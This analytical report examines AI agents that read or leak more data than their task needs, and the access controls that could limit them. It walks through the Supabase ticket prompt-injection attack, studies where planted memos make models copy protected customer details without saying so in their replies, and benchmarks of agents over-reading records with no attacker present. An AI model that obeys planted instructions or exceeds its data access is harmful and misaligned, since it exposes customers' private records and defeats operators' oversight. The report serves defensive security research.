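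The WorkOS case is also the only one of these in which investigators found an AI agent at work. In the Drift theft, the attackers took a chatbot's tokens and sent their own queries, without tricking the chatbot itself. The Klue attackers used ordinary scripts in the same way. Someone who attacks through a company's agent doesn't need to steal a token or guess a password. If the text of a support ticket misleads the agent, the agent makes the reads itself, with its own token and from its usual address.

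## How do AI agents come to read or send more than the task needs?

An agent with a valid token can read or send more than its task needs because someone has planted text in a ticket or document that redirects it, or because it overreaches on its own while doing a legitimate task. Researchers have demonstrated the first on a real product and measured the second in simulated workplaces.

### A support ticket with instructions in it

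Supabase provides databases to software developers, along with an MCP server through which an AI agent can query them. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent set up this way. As the programmer Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes it, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker files a support ticket. Its text tells the agent to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
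2. A developer asks Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to list the latest tickets.
3. Cursor fetches the tickets, so the attacker's text becomes part of the model's input.
4. The model follows the text as an instruction. It reads the private table and posts a message with the contents.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the message.

The developer's request needed only the tickets. The database had row-level filters, but the agent used the `service_role` account, which is exempt from them.

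Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together put an agent in danger: it can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. Here a single MCP server supplied all three. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have prevented the agent from sending data out by writing to the ticket.

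Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company said it had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using language models to look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but "did not eliminate it".

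Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a working business. A developer building a prototype can follow this, but a support agent has to work on real customers' records. Supabase also advised users to approve each tool call by hand, but warned that they would tire of doing so. It cautioned that read-only mode still leaves the agent open to planted text. An agent that cannot write to the database may have another way to send data out, such as an email tool.

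Supabase promised tokens with finer limits on tools and data. Its current documentation for the server lists three restrictions: read-only mode, access to a single project, and a choice of tool groups. Supabase recommends the first two and includes them in the server address that developers copy from its dashboard. A developer who enters the address without any settings gets access to every project in the account. None of the restrictions limits the agent to particular tables or rows, and one of the standard tools runs any database query the model writes.

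### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

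The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when Tymshare added the permission.

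Tymshare first tried a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the program a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file could not give the program a capability for it.

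A support agent is a deputy in the same position. Its token gives it the company's access to 200,000 records, but the text of ticket 8123 comes from one customer, who has no right to anyone else's record. If that text leads the agent to fetch customer 4712's record, the server receives a proper request from a trusted program.

The agent's confusion is also more fundamental than the compiler's. The customer at Tymshare was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file, but the author of a malicious ticket is not the agent's user. A compiler also never mistakes the source code it processes for a new command from its operator, while a language model receives the employee's request and the ticket as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them.

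### Planted text that leaves the task alone

An attacker can plant text to get an agent to put too much data into a tool call while the agent carries on with its original task. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, where the agent had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The agent could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the test's rules barred it from including them in the call. In five out of six sessions, the agent also received a memo in which the attacker said that the call had to include these details. In the mildest memo, the attacker asked for proof of age, and in the strongest, the attacker claimed that a compliance manager had overridden the privacy rules.

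Dong and colleagues combined six levels of pressure, including one with no memo, with four levels of privacy instruction. Five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude family, ran each combination once, for 120 sessions in all. In 60 of them the model copied at least one protected detail, and those 60 calls contained 3.25 of the four details on average. Stricter instructions helped:

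| Privacy instruction given to the model | Sessions with copied details |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

All eight failures under the strictest instruction came from Claude models. This is weak evidence about which company's models are safer, because each model had only six sessions at each level. Eleven of the 120 responses contained no readable tool call and were counted as safe. Ten of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5, so its low overall rate of five failures in 24 may understate how often it fails.

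The experiment used a single invented task, and the software captured each call without running it, so no data left the system. The published rates do not separate sessions with a memo from those without one. Some of the copying may therefore have come from the form, which had empty fields for the customer's details with or without a memo.

Dong and colleagues searched the models' replies for wording that admitted to an exception from the rules. The two DeepSeek models copied protected details in 26 sessions, and none of their replies contained such wording, so a monitor would have had to inspect the calls, not just the replies, to detect the copying.

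### Overreach with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its task even when every text it reads is harmless. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but the agent also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

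Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each meant to have a permitted route that was enough to finish the job and a tempting shortcut. The results of earlier calls contained details that made an extra look-up seem useful, but no instruction to make it. They tested thirteen models over 25,207 runs. Each task had a fixed list of calls that went too far, and a run counted as overreach if any call matched the list. A separate language model judged whether the agent had finished the job.

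Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 per cent of its runs and overreached in 57 per cent. Five Qwen models completed 90 to 93 per cent and overreached in 43 to 61 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in only 3 per cent, but mostly because it failed to do the work, completing just 27 per cent. The most common fault was reading data outside the permitted range, usually fairly early, while the agent was gathering background. Overreaching was rarely necessary, since at least one run finished without it on 86 per cent of the tasks.

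These rates do not measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call their test set a stress test, and they kept a task only if the agent overreached in at least two of eight trial runs. Both models used in those trials were also among the 13 tested, and one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate. A person who checked 20 of the finished tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them.

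A second study shows that the measured rate of overreach depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that Cao and colleagues also used. It exceeded its authority in 4.6 per cent of runs on Tu and Tu's tasks, compared with 45 per cent on Cao's. The two studies define overreach differently, and Tu and Tu reminded the model in the prompt to use no more authority than it needed. Even so, the tenfold gap is a reason not to apply either figure to a real support desk.

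Tu and Tu then trained the model with a penalty for unneeded authority. Its rate fell to 0.8 per cent in the best of three training runs, and it completed more tasks than before. Developers can apparently train away some of this behaviour, at least on tasks built like those in training. Tu and Tu recommend such training as an addition to permission checks, not as a replacement.

### Why a helpful agent reads too much

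Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, offer an explanation based on the costs of two mistakes. An agent can leave out a tool that the task needs, or call one that it does not. Let *p* be the chance that the task needs a given tool:

```
expected cost of calling the tool  = (1 - p) × cost of an unneeded call
expected cost of leaving it out    = p × cost of a missing call

call the tool if
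    p > cost of an unneeded call / (cost of an unneeded call + cost of a missing call)
```

Suppose missing a needed call is four times as bad as making an unneeded one. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, and the agent should call any tool that is more likely than that to be needed. A model that has learned to avoid incomplete answers more strongly than unnecessary look-ups will therefore read too much. *OVERACT* presents this as a way to interpret models' behaviour, not as a proven account of what happens inside them.

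If this account is right, vague requests should produce more unneeded calls, because more tools seem relevant. To test this, the researchers wrote 240 requests in three versions each, from precise to vague, without changing which tools each request strictly needed. For example, checking a bank balance takes one call, but agents sometimes also fetched the transaction history, savings details or card information.

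All seven models called more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 times the necessary number for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio was close to one for precise requests and 2.7 for vague ones. An instruction like "resolve ticket 8123" specifies the ticket but not which data to read, so an agent could also call more tools than it needs.

Some of the extra calls may have been welcome, since the test is based on the literal wording of the request and counts even helpful guesses as faults. People who rated 340 of the extra calls considered 71 per cent unwanted, 12 per cent wanted and the rest neutral. For vague requests, the wanted share rose to 16 per cent.

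*OVERACT* scores agents by comparing the tools they call with a list, without using a language model as judge. It records only which tools an agent calls, so an agent that used `read_customers` to copy the entire table while resolving ticket 8123 would get a perfect score, because the ticket requires that tool.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the data that tools return to agents. In one group of its cases, the same tool accepts either a list of named fields or `fields="*"`, which returns everything. For example, if a task needs two of a patient's laboratory results, a request naming those fields returns only those two values, but `fields="*"` also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

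*PrivacyPeek* tests AI agents on 1,182 cases. Each case uses invented records, involves no attacker and has a permitted way to reach the answer. GPT-5.1 read personal data outside the task in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48 per cent. Telling the models to avoid this lowered the rates to 12 and 36 per cent. As in Cao's study, the models that completed more tasks tended to read more than they should, although GPT-5.1 read far less than the Claude models while completing about as many tasks. The main measure checks the returned data against a list fixed beforehand by people, so it depends on their judgement of what each task needed, not on a model's.

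### Tests in customer service

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a test built by Salesforce researchers, is closer to support-desk work. It gives agents tools to search Salesforce systems filled with tens of thousands of invented records. Most of the questions test ordinary office work, but some ask outright for another customer's details, internal sales figures or unpublished company rules, which the agent should refuse to share.

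Under the standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3 per cent of the time. This is Hardy's problem in its simplest form, because the agent uses its own access to fetch data for someone who has no right to it. With explicit guidelines on confidential data, the refusal rate in single exchanges rose to 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only to 2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 24 per cent, while its success on customer-facing tasks fell from 39 to 33 per cent. The refusal rates also depend on how GPT-4o classified the responses.

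The models in *CRMArena-Pro* date from 2024 and early 2025. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of customer service, covers 120 tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, with separate scores for the result and the procedure. Seven models reached the right result in 69 per cent of 840 runs, but both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14 per cent. In one example, an agent correctly files a customer's dispute with a bank but omits a notice that the rules require. The test uses fixed rules to check things such as the order of steps, and a language model to judge the wording.

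*CXBench* shows why a company cannot judge an agent by its results, though it does not directly measure how much agents read beyond what they need. Ticket 8123 looks equally well resolved whether the agent read one customer's record or all 200,000.

Evidence on over-reading by newer models comes from outside customer service. Tu and Tu used a test called FORTIS to check whether agents choose the least powerful skill that will do the job. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found substantial overuse of authority, and more when requests were incomplete. Greater ability does not seem to have solved the problem, though these tests use simulated work and many of the models are smaller or older than those a company would now deploy.

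### Which failures would a scope check have stopped?

In the Supabase attack, a token without write access would have kept the agent from posting the private table to the ticket, but not from reading the table. Preventing the read would have required a token limited to the tickets table. Even that limit protects only data stored outside that table, and support tickets can contain secrets too, as Cloudflare found when it searched the text stolen through Drift.

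Scopes could also have stopped overreach that crossed from one kind of data to another. The agent drafting an email could not have searched the manager's mailbox without a scope for reading mail. An agent asked for a bank balance could not have fetched card details if those required a separate scope that its token lacked.

*OVERACT* suggests how narrow the token would have to be. When the prompt listed exactly the tools a request needed, the models made almost no extra calls and still made 95 per cent of the necessary ones. When the list included tools the request didn't need, extra calls rose roughly in proportion. A server can enforce such a list more firmly than a prompt can, but a support agent's standing token has to cover every kind of ticket, so it permits much that any one ticket doesn't need.

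The other failures would have passed the check. A request for `fields="*"` uses the same tool as a request for two fields. Dong's models copied the customer's details into a call they were supposed to make. The agents in *CRMArena-Pro* needed access to customer records for their ordinary work, and the server cannot tell from a scope who will read the answer.

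## Can a permission state what the data is for?

An OAuth scope names a type of data but not the reason for reading it. For decades, privacy laws have restricted those reasons, and since the early 2000s database researchers have tried to turn the laws into checks that software can make. Their systems can compare a request's stated purpose with the purposes a customer agreed to, but verifying that the stated purpose is the real one has proved much harder.

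### Purpose in privacy law

Under Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. A related rule, data minimisation, limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, an organisation must tell people the purpose when it obtains their data.

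*Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) traces the idea of limiting data to a stated purpose to the first data protection laws of the 1970s, and notes that organisations have mostly applied it through office procedures, not software. One reason is that a word like "incompatible" calls for judgement. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the work between privacy experts and software. The experts decide case-specific questions, such as which legal ground applies and whether people know the purpose. The software combines their answers with general GDPR rules and authorises the processing if it finds a lawful basis. The experts' answers expire, so somebody has to review them.

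American health law has a similar rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that hospitals and insurers must take reasonable steps to limit their use of medical information to the minimum needed for their purpose.

A hospital meets this rule by writing policies that name the groups of staff who need access, the types of information they need and the conditions that apply. It doesn't have to review each use individually, only unusual requests and disclosures. A hospital may let its doctors and nurses open entire records, and the rule doesn't apply when a doctor requests records to treat someone.

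HIPAA's rules depend on the purpose of access, but hospitals enforce them largely through roles and types of data, as the support company does with its token's scope. If a nurse's role covers every patient, the system will let her open a neighbour's file out of curiosity, even though HIPAA forbids it.

### Van Buren and the open gate

Reading data for a purpose the reader knows is forbidden is not necessarily a computer crime in the United States. The Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant whose acquaintance, working with the FBI, offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Van Buren signed in to the police database from a patrol car with valid credentials and found the record, although the department's training had made clear that officers must not use the database for personal reasons.

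A jury convicted Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed. Its majority held that people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" question, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter that part of the system. Van Buren could retrieve licence-plate records, so his motive for doing so made no difference.

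The statute's history supported this reading. The 1984 version covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress later removed the reference to purposes. The majority also worried that if breaking an employer's computer policy were a crime, an employee who read the news at work could be a criminal. An employer can forbid staff to open a database for private ends or to use its contents for private ends. The two rules cover much the same conduct, yet guilt might depend on which one the employer wrote.

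The Supreme Court of the United States decided the case six to three (docket *No. 19-783*). The dissenters argued that a person is entitled to information only when the circumstances give proper grounds for obtaining it.

The majority's test works much like a scope check. An employee who has the agent copy all 200,000 records for a competitor would apparently not exceed authorised access, because every record was already open to that employee. Schneier (2021) concludes in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* that prosecutors will have to charge such employees under other laws. The decision also does not change the company's own duties under privacy law.

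In a footnote, the majority left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Schneier finds this confusing because the ruling seems to settle the matter. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also describes uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. A company that wants a limit to count under the Act is therefore safer if its software enforces that limit.

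### Attaching purposes to data

Bertino, Li and Byun point out in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection* that privacy policies concern which data people use for which purposes. Ordinary access rules instead concern which users perform which actions. Purpose-based access control adds a check on purpose, allowing a read only if the purpose of the request matches the purposes attached to the data.

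Four researchers at IBM sketched an early design. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, named it after the oath by which physicians promise to keep patients' secrets. In their example, an online bookseller has two customers. Alice agrees to let the shop use personal data for a purchase and nothing else, while Bob also agrees to registration and book recommendations. The database handles them as follows:

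1. It stores the agreed purposes with each customer's records.
2. Every query arrives with a purpose label, such as "recommendations".
3. Before running the query, the database checks whether this user may read these fields for that purpose. Customer-service staff may read email addresses for "purchase" but not card numbers.
4. While the query runs, the database hides all records that lack the query's purpose. A "recommendations" query finds Bob's books but not Alice's.
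5. Before releasing the results, the database compares the query with past queries by the same user for the same purpose, and flags it if it looks unusual.

The design also deletes data when its purposes lapse, after one month for Alice's order and ten years for Bob's, so a later thief would find less to take.

Agrawal and colleagues tested their sketch against a case much like session B. Mallory, a dishonest member of the customer-service staff, decides to steal the email addresses of all registered customers. The purpose label does not stop the theft, and the query passes steps 3 and 4, because customer service regularly uses email addresses to answer questions about orders. Only step 5 catches it. The database might have learned that customer service reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only for customers with open orders. It would then flag Mallory's query for the number of records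 and the status of the orders.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, defined the matching more exactly. They arranged purposes in a tree, from general to specific. For the support company, the tree might look like this:

```
any purpose
    support
        billing complaint
        technical fault
    marketing
        marketing by email
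        marketing by phone
```

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. The rule for a request is then:

```
allow   if the purpose is an allowed purpose or lies below one, and
           it is not a prohibited purpose and lies neither
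           above nor below one
refuse  otherwise
```

Suppose customer 4711 allows support and marketing but prohibits marketing by email. A request to use the customer's data for "billing complaint" succeeds because that purpose falls under "support". A request for "marketing by phone" also succeeds, but one for "marketing" fails because that purpose includes marketing by email, and the requester might use the data to send emails.

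The matching works, since Byun built a prototype for Oracle's database software and Wolf and colleagues list later versions for four other database systems. But if session B labels each of its 1,000 calls "billing complaint", every call passes, because every customer allows their records to be used for support.

The company could add a separate purpose for each ticket and attach it only to the record of the customer who opened it. Session B would then fail if it used the label "ticket 8123". But this check would amount to comparing customer numbers, and it would still let the curious employee read the record of customer 4711.

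### Three ways to learn the purpose of a request

A system has to know the purpose of a request before it can match that purpose with anything. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) gives three ways to learn the purpose, taken from Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. The system can ask the user, give each application a fixed purpose, or infer the purpose from the context.

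Asking users to state their purpose "requires complete trust on the users", Byun and Li write. The 2005 design reduces the risk of a false claim by checking the declared purpose against the user's role. An administrator can add conditions, such as working hours, a particular machine, or a particular duty within a team. These checks stop a warehouse worker from claiming to answer billing complaints, but they don't stop the curious employee, who has the right role and a real ticket.

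Roles are a poor guide to purpose in other workplaces too. Tschantz and colleagues note that some hospitals let physicians open any record, because a refusal could cause a delay in an emergency. In those hospitals, a physician's role is consistent with almost every read, whatever its purpose.

Declarations are even weaker with an agent, because the model can write both the call and its label. If planted text in ticket 8123 can get the agent to fetch all customer records, it can also get the agent to label the calls "billing complaint". A declaration is worth checking only against something the agent doesn't control, such as the company's list of open tickets.

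A fixed purpose suits a program that does one job, such as sending monthly bills. Programmers can check that the program keeps to that purpose before it runs. In a method Tschantz and colleagues describe, programmers label each piece of data and each part of the code with a purpose, and the compiler reports an error if data can flow into code with a different label. The method ignores the circumstances the code runs in, so it treats a given use of the data as always right or always wrong.

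This approach fails for programs with several uses. Roy runs a coding agent on software that simulates fluid flow. Some of the files contain unpublished scientific models. The compiler has to read them to build the software, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads leaves the machine. Exempting the compiler from the ban in effect gives it a fixed purpose, but the agent can run the compiler in a mode that prints a file in full. A support agent has more uses than a compiler, since the same registered application may answer complaints, write reports and help move a database.

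The remaining option is to infer the purpose, which Byun and Li judged hard to do accurately. Step 5 of the Hippocratic design attempts this. Tschantz and colleagues point out that such a detector avoids false alarms only if the permitted behaviour is limited or follows a recognisable pattern, but work on support tickets varies a good deal. An operating system has even less information. Roy observes that it has only indirect signs of purpose, such as which program opened a file, what started that program, and where the output goes.

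### Purpose as a step in a workflow

A purpose label can also be too vague to restrict anything. If a company collects email addresses for "communication", it can claim that both bills and advertisements qualify. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) gives this example and defines a purpose more strictly, as a workflow, which is a set of steps that achieves the purpose when completed in a certain order. The purpose of a read then depends on its place among the other steps.

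Their example is a company that finds jobs for students. An employee interviews the student, who then decides whether to release exam results. An employee may read the work history either way, but may read the results only if the student agrees. A different employee must search for jobs, to keep the process unbiased, and the interviewer presents them to the student.

When someone asks to perform a step, a monitor checks that the company's rules and the student's choices both allow it, and that the workflow can still finish. Suppose Bob is the only employee permitted to do any of the company's steps. The monitor won't let him hold even the opening interview, because a different employee would later have to search for jobs, and no other employee is permitted to. Without the second check, Bob would read the student's profile for a job search that could never finish.

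To look ahead like this, the monitor has to check at every request whether some assignment of staff to the remaining steps would work. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the workflow and the number of rules about who may do what.

For a complaint about a double charge, the workflow might be to open the ticket, read the customer's account details, charges and refunds, and report the answer. Copying the whole table is not a step in that workflow, so a monitor would refuse the first call of session B. Each request names the person whose data it concerns, but De Masellis and colleagues let that person change between steps, so a single read of customer 4712's charges might get through. To prevent this, the company would have to add a rule that all reads for a ticket concern the customer who opened it.

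Someone also has to write the workflow in advance, which is reasonable for a process with a few known routes. This fits agents less well, because companies use them partly for work in which the route depends on what the agent finds. Checking against the workflow also wouldn't catch the curious employee, who follows the approved steps exactly.

### Purpose as part of a plan

People make plans to achieve their goals, so Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning for that purpose. This definition doesn't depend on a list of approved routes. An auditor cannot observe the planning, but can work out what the best plans for the purpose would contain and compare them with the log.

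To do this, the auditor describes the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. It consists of:

- the states the situation can be in, including what the person has already done
- the actions available in each state
- the probability of each next state after an action
- a reward, which is a number for how much an action in a given state serves the purpose
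- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less

A strategy picks an action *a* for every state *q*. The value of following it from *q* onwards is:

```
V(q) = r(q, a) + γ × [sum over next states q' of  P(q' given q, a) × V(q')]
```

Here *r* is the reward and *P* the probability. The best strategies are those with the highest value.

In the auditor's model of the physician who sends an X-ray to a private practice, the X-ray alone has a 90 per cent chance of settling the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the practice's test has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Given these probabilities, sending the X-ray is part of the best plan for treatment, even when the test fails.

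An optimal plan can still include pointless steps if they don't make the result worse. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also require that the plan have no redundant actions, meaning actions without which the others would have achieved as much. This is weaker than requiring every action to be necessary. Suppose a physician must consult one of two equally good specialists. Neither specialist is necessary, but the consultation the physician chooses is not redundant, because without it the patient would have no diagnosis.

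### Ticket 8123 as a planning problem

Suppose the purpose is to resolve ticket 8123. The agent must read customer 4711's account details, charges and refunds before it can explain the double charge. Suppose also that reporting the correct answer earns a reward of 10, reads earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With three reads before the answer, the discounted reward is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

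| Plan | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three reads of customer 4711, then the answer | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | Best plan |
| The same, with a read of customer 4712 before the answer | 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 | Worse, because the answer comes later |
| The same, with a read of customer 4712 after the answer | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | Equal in value, but redundant |

The three reads can come in any order, so there are six best plans, and none of them includes reading customer 4712's record. If the log contains that read, the auditor can rule out ticket 8123 as its purpose.

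Tschantz and colleagues give an algorithm for the comparison. It first looks for logged actions that are worth no more than stopping, which catches the late read in the table's last row. It then solves the model twice, first without and then with a penalty for departing from the log. The penalty, 201 in this example, is so large that the best strategy repeats the logged actions. If the agent read customer 4712's record before answering, the value drops from 7.29 to 6.56, so no best strategy could have produced that log.

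The verdict depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the charges show that the second payment was for customer 4712's order. In that state, the agent cannot explain the charge without looking at customer 4712's record, so the read belongs to the best plan. The auditor therefore needs to know what the agent had learned before each call, as well as which calls it made. Someone also has to specify the states and rewards for each kind of ticket. An audit that only links each read to an open ticket is a less precise version of the same test, but it takes less work.

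### What the log cannot confirm

A log that contains only the three reads of customer 4711 fits both the best plan for the ticket and the best plan of an employee who has promised to sell this customer's details. If the reward of 10 is given for the sale instead, the best plan still starts with the same three reads. It can also include answering the complaint, because an unresolved ticket might attract attention.

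Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Because of it, an auditor can refute a claimed purpose but never confirm it. They regard this as a small loss, because a person whose log fits the plan is at least behaving like an honest one. That is reassuring about the reads, but less so about what the employee does with the data afterwards. If the employee later sells customer 4711's details, the harm comes from the sale, which the access log does not cover.

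When a rule forbids a particular purpose, an auditor can prove compliance by ruling that purpose out. For example, Yahoo promised not to use the content of stored emails for marketing. If the company's actions fit no best plan for marketing, the auditor can conclude that it kept the promise, but if they do fit one, the auditor cannot tell whether it did.

Both conclusions assume that people plan perfectly. An honest employee who takes a roundabout route to the answer will look guilty, and a company that uses emails for marketing but does it badly may look innocent. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking further any action that fits no permitted plan and serves the forbidden purpose even slightly.

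The account also gives doubtful results when people pursue several purposes at once. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller from Philadelphia could drive to a business meeting in New York or to a lecture in Washington, but has to fly to attend both. Neither event alone would have made flying the best choice, so each flight seems to be for both events. That would mean the lecture's organisers should pay for the flight to New York, which seems wrong.

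Support work can raise the same problem. An employee might ask the agent to resolve ticket 8123 and check whether other customers have had the same fault. The agent would then have a good reason to read customer 4712's charges, but an auditor who looked only at the ticket would report a violation.

Because hidden motives are hard to prove, Tschantz and colleagues see a case for rules that remove the temptation. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. The support company could likewise assign a ticket to someone else if an employee knows the customer. It would lose a little efficiency and depend on employees to report which customers they know, but it wouldn't have to work out why anybody opened a record.

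### Do an agent's recorded instructions reveal its purpose?

The company can store the text an agent works from, including its standing instructions, the employee's request, and everything its tools return. A physician's reasons for a referral, by contrast, leave no record. An agent also has no debts and no friends among the customers, so if it reads customer 4711's record after a request to resolve ticket 8123, it is much less likely than a bribed support worker to be secretly planning to sell the data.

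The stored text is most useful when a read looks wrong. If the agent opened customer 4712's record, an auditor can search the text for the cause. The employee may have asked for the record, a charge may have led the agent to it, or someone may have planted an instruction in the ticket. If a person had opened the record, the auditor would have to ask why and then decide whether to believe the answer. A system can also use the employee's request before the agent reads anything, to work out which records the agent may fetch.

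However, stored text that shows what the model received may not show which part the model acted on. If the employee's request and a planted instruction could both explain a read, the auditor has to guess which one caused it. The agent's own account is weak evidence. In tests by Dong and colleagues, two models copied protected details into their calls, but their replies did not mention any exception.

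Agents are also poor planners. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, they often read more than a task needed, although no attacker had given them another goal. By the planning test, those extra reads were not for the task, but it is fairer to say that the agents were trying to do the task and chose badly. The distinction hardly matters for a permission check, because the task didn't need the data in either case, but it is very important to an investigator who has to decide whether somebody misused the agent or the agent read too much.

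The record of instructions also doesn't show why a person gave them, and a dishonest employee can use the same words as an honest one. If Van Buren had used an agent to look up the licence plate, the agent's log would have contained a police officer's request for a search, with no mention of the $5,000.

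## Can a token be limited to one ticket?

A scope cannot specify a ticket, but extensions to OAuth let a token contain details such as a ticket number, a customer and the types of data the agent needs. A server that checks these details can refuse session B. The company then has to decide which customer each ticket concerns, make every server check the details, and find another way to limit access for tasks whose records nobody can list in advance.

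### A request that names ticket 8123

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a field called `authorization_details` for requests too specific for a scope, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The field holds a list of permissions, each with a type that the service defines. Each permission can use standard fields for the server's address, the actions, the types of data and the identifier of a record, and services can add their own fields.

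For ticket 8123, the support company could define a type called `customer_record` and have the agent's software send this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "customer_record",
      "locations": ["https://crm.example.com/mcp"],
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "4711",
      "datatypes": ["account", "charges", "refunds"],
      "ticket": "8123",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z"
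    }
  ]
}
```

The company added the last two fields itself. A token already has a lifetime, but a separate expiry is useful if one token contains several permissions that should end at different times.

Within one permission, every action applies to every type of data. If the company listed both `read` and `write` above, the agent could change the customer's charges as well as read them. To let the agent read charges but write only refunds, the company would need two permissions.

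The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown field, so a programmer who misspells `identifier` gets an error instead of a token for every customer. If the request is acceptable, the authorization server puts the approved details in the token or supplies them when the resource server looks up the token.

### Where session B fails

The resource server can now compare the operands of each call with the token:

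```
check(token, call) = allow   if the token and the permission are unexpired and
                                the call's action is in actions and
                                the call's customer_id equals identifier and
                                all the data it requests is in datatypes
                     refuse  otherwise
```

Session B can copy the table in pages of 200, or start with customer 4711 and then read one customer at a time. Both versions fail:

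| Call | What it requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session A, calls 1 to 3 | Account, charges and refunds of customer 4711 | Allowed |
| Session B in pages, call 1 | 200 records, starting at record 0 | Refused, because it has no customer number |
| Session B one at a time, calls 1 to 3 | The same data as session A | Allowed |
| Session B one at a time, call 4 | Account of customer 4712 | Refused, because the customer is wrong |

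The first refusal happens only if the server treats a missing customer number as a mismatch. Session B's paged request contains no customer number, so if the server compares numbers only when a call includes one, the request passes and the agent gets the whole table.

The token does not stop the curious employee who has a real ticket from customer 4711, because it allows exactly the three reads the employee wants.

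### The server has to use the extra details

Lodderstedt and colleagues let each service decide how its resource server processes the details. A server that checks only scopes will ignore them, so if the token also contains `customers.read`, the server will allow both sessions, as before. The standard recommends that a service use either scopes or detailed permissions, not both. Leaving out the scope is also safer for the support company, because a server that nobody has updated will then refuse both sessions, and the support desk will soon notice that session A fails.

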